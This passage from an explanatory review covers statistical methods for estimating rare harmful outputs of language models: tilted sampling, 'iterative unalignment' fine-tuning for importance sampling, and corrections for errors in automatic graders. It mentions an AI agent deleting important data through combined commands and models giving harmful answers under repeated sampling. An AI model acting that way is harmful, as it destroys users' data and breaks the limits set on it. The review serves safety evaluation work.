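where p(y) is the original model's probability of the completion y, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the original model. At λ = 2, a completion that scores three points higher than another becomes e⁶, or about 400, times as likely relative to it.

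Nobody can sample from these tilted distributions token by token, so the method uses a Markov chain. It cuts the current completion at a random point and writes a new ending. If the original model writes that ending and all completions have the same length, the model's probabilities cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and the chain accepts the new completion with probability

$$\min\{1,\; e^{\lambda(S(y')-S(y))}\}.$$

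Chemists call this transition path sampling. It works well for refreshing text because a new ending from the model reads naturally. Unlike Weighted Ensemble, the method can also rewrite an opening.

The last step pools the completions from all the tilts and gives each a weight of

$$w(y) = \left[\sum_j \alpha_j\,\frac{e^{\lambda_j S(y)}}{Z(\lambda_j)}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of samples from tilt j. The values Z(λ) are unknown, but each is an average that the pooled samples can estimate, so the algorithm solves for all of them together. Liu and colleagues list this method among those that may fail when the event grows. That seems too harsh for a pool that includes λ = 0 and several intermediate tilts, because such a pool has completions at ordinary scores as well as extreme ones.

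Dorman and colleagues applied the method to an even smaller TinyStories model. They studied how often it writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula, and how often it writes completions with extremely high or low probabilities. These scores are exact and take little compute, so they used no grader. For events whose score takes a lot of compute, they suggest tilting by a correlated score that takes less.

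### Events without a usable score

All the methods so far need something to guide the search. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, argue that for some events no usable score exists. Their example is an AI agent that deletes important data through a combination of commands. We can clearly tell whether this happened, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a harmless session came to it.

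They consider three possible scores. The yes-or-no answer is 0 for almost every session, so it can't show which sessions are closer to the event. The chance that the event will eventually happen, which is the ψ of Weighted Ensemble, would be perfect, but calculating it is the original problem. GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. The third option is to train a model to predict the event from ordinary sessions, but if the event has probability p, finding each positive example would take about 1/p sessions. The steered model and twisted sequential Monte Carlo have the same problem, since both learn from examples of the behaviour.

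Their solution is to define the event separately from the signal that guides the search. For example, deleting data requires a delete command, so the search can favour sessions in which the agent issues one. A yes-or-no check then determines which of those sessions count. The signal may include many harmless sessions, which only waste samples. But it should not exclude any important way the event can happen, because responses that the search neglects will rarely be sampled and will carry huge weights when they are.

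Iterative unalignment puts this into practice by adjusting the model's own weights. At each training step the changed model writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm increases

$$\text{signal} - \lambda \times \text{divergence from the original model},$$

averaged over the batch. The penalty λ rises when the importance weights become uneven and falls when they are even. After training, the changed model generates new responses for an ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

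Yang and colleagues tested this on events with known probabilities, mostly whether a chosen token v appears anywhere in a response of L tokens. These have a convenient exact formula:

$$p = E\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ not in } y_{<\ell}\}\right],$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the response before position ℓ. Every ordinary response contributes the chance that v would have come next at each position, even if it never did. For the rarest events with 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, this gave reference values with a relative standard error below 1%. Most other tests of language models have had no trustworthy reference at such probabilities.

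For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in those 50-token responses, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for crude Monte Carlo. Even counting the 38,400 additional responses used in training for each event, the method reduced total computation more than 800-fold.

The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three words all had to appear, in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold, at a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. When the three words were common enough to give the event a probability of 0.7%, training meant that the method needed about 150 times as much computation as crude Monte Carlo. These savings aren't comparable with the 2.16 for Weighted Ensemble, which is a ratio of variances. They are based on a target that 95% of estimates must meet, so they don't reflect the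 rare extreme overestimates that can dominate a variance.

The same researchers also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on the token events, using 1.38 times as much computation as a small iterative-unalignment estimate. The method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

All of these tests used a very good guiding signal, such as the model's own log-probability of the target token. The delete command would be a cruder guide, and in preliminary experiments the error grew as the signal matched the event less closely. Weighted Ensemble can also use a guide that is separate from the event, because its groups don't have to involve the event's score. It could group an agent's unfinished sessions by their activations, or by whether the agent has gained permission to delete files, and apply the yes-or-no check at the end. Liu and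 colleagues didn't test such events, but their result for random groups shows how much worse the method would do with a poor guide.

### Errors in the automatic grader

Human readers can't judge millions of responses, so an automatic grader usually decides which ones count. Suppose it flags a fraction s of the harmful responses and a fraction f of the harmless ones. The sampling methods then estimate

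$$P(\text{flagged}) = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

instead of p. If p = 10⁻⁶, s = 0.9 and f = 10⁻⁴, the result is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high, and nearly all the flagged responses are harmless. Better sampling would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Missed failures matter less in this example, since they lower the estimate by a tenth, although a grader that misses a whole kind of harm could hide most of the problem.

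Even a very small grader error rate can matter. In the repeated-sampling test by Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 responses per request, Olmo-3-7B gave at least one flagged response to 17.9% of the requests. A grader that wrongly flagged one response in 50,000 would produce a figure of about 18% even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. This doesn't mean that the flagged responses were false alarms, but ruling that out by testing the grader on harmless responses would require a very large sample. By the rule of three, showing that the false-flag rate f is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million harmless responses without a single flag.

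Checking the flagged responses takes far less work. An analyst can draw some of them in proportion to their weights, have people read them, and multiply the probability of a flag by the share that are truly harmful. If the probability of a flag is 10⁻⁴ and readers find one truly harmful response among 100, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the probability of a truly harmful response could be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Reading more responses then improves the estimate much more than running more samples. With Weighted Ensemble, the responses should come from several independent runs, because flagged responses from one run may share an opening and be flagged correctly or wrongly together.

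The grader also limits how much detail a probability curve can show. The StrongREJECT grader that Angell and colleagues used gives only five scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. A curve based on these scores has only a few steps, and moving the cut-off by 0.25 adds or removes all the responses with one of the scores.

If the readers find a systematic mistake, the analyst can correct the grader and rerun it on the saved responses. For a Weighted Ensemble run, the new estimate is unbiased whether the correction removes false alarms or adds failures that the old grader missed. Samples from a steered model still work if the correction only removes false alarms, but if it adds failures, the steering may have made them too rare to appear in the samples.
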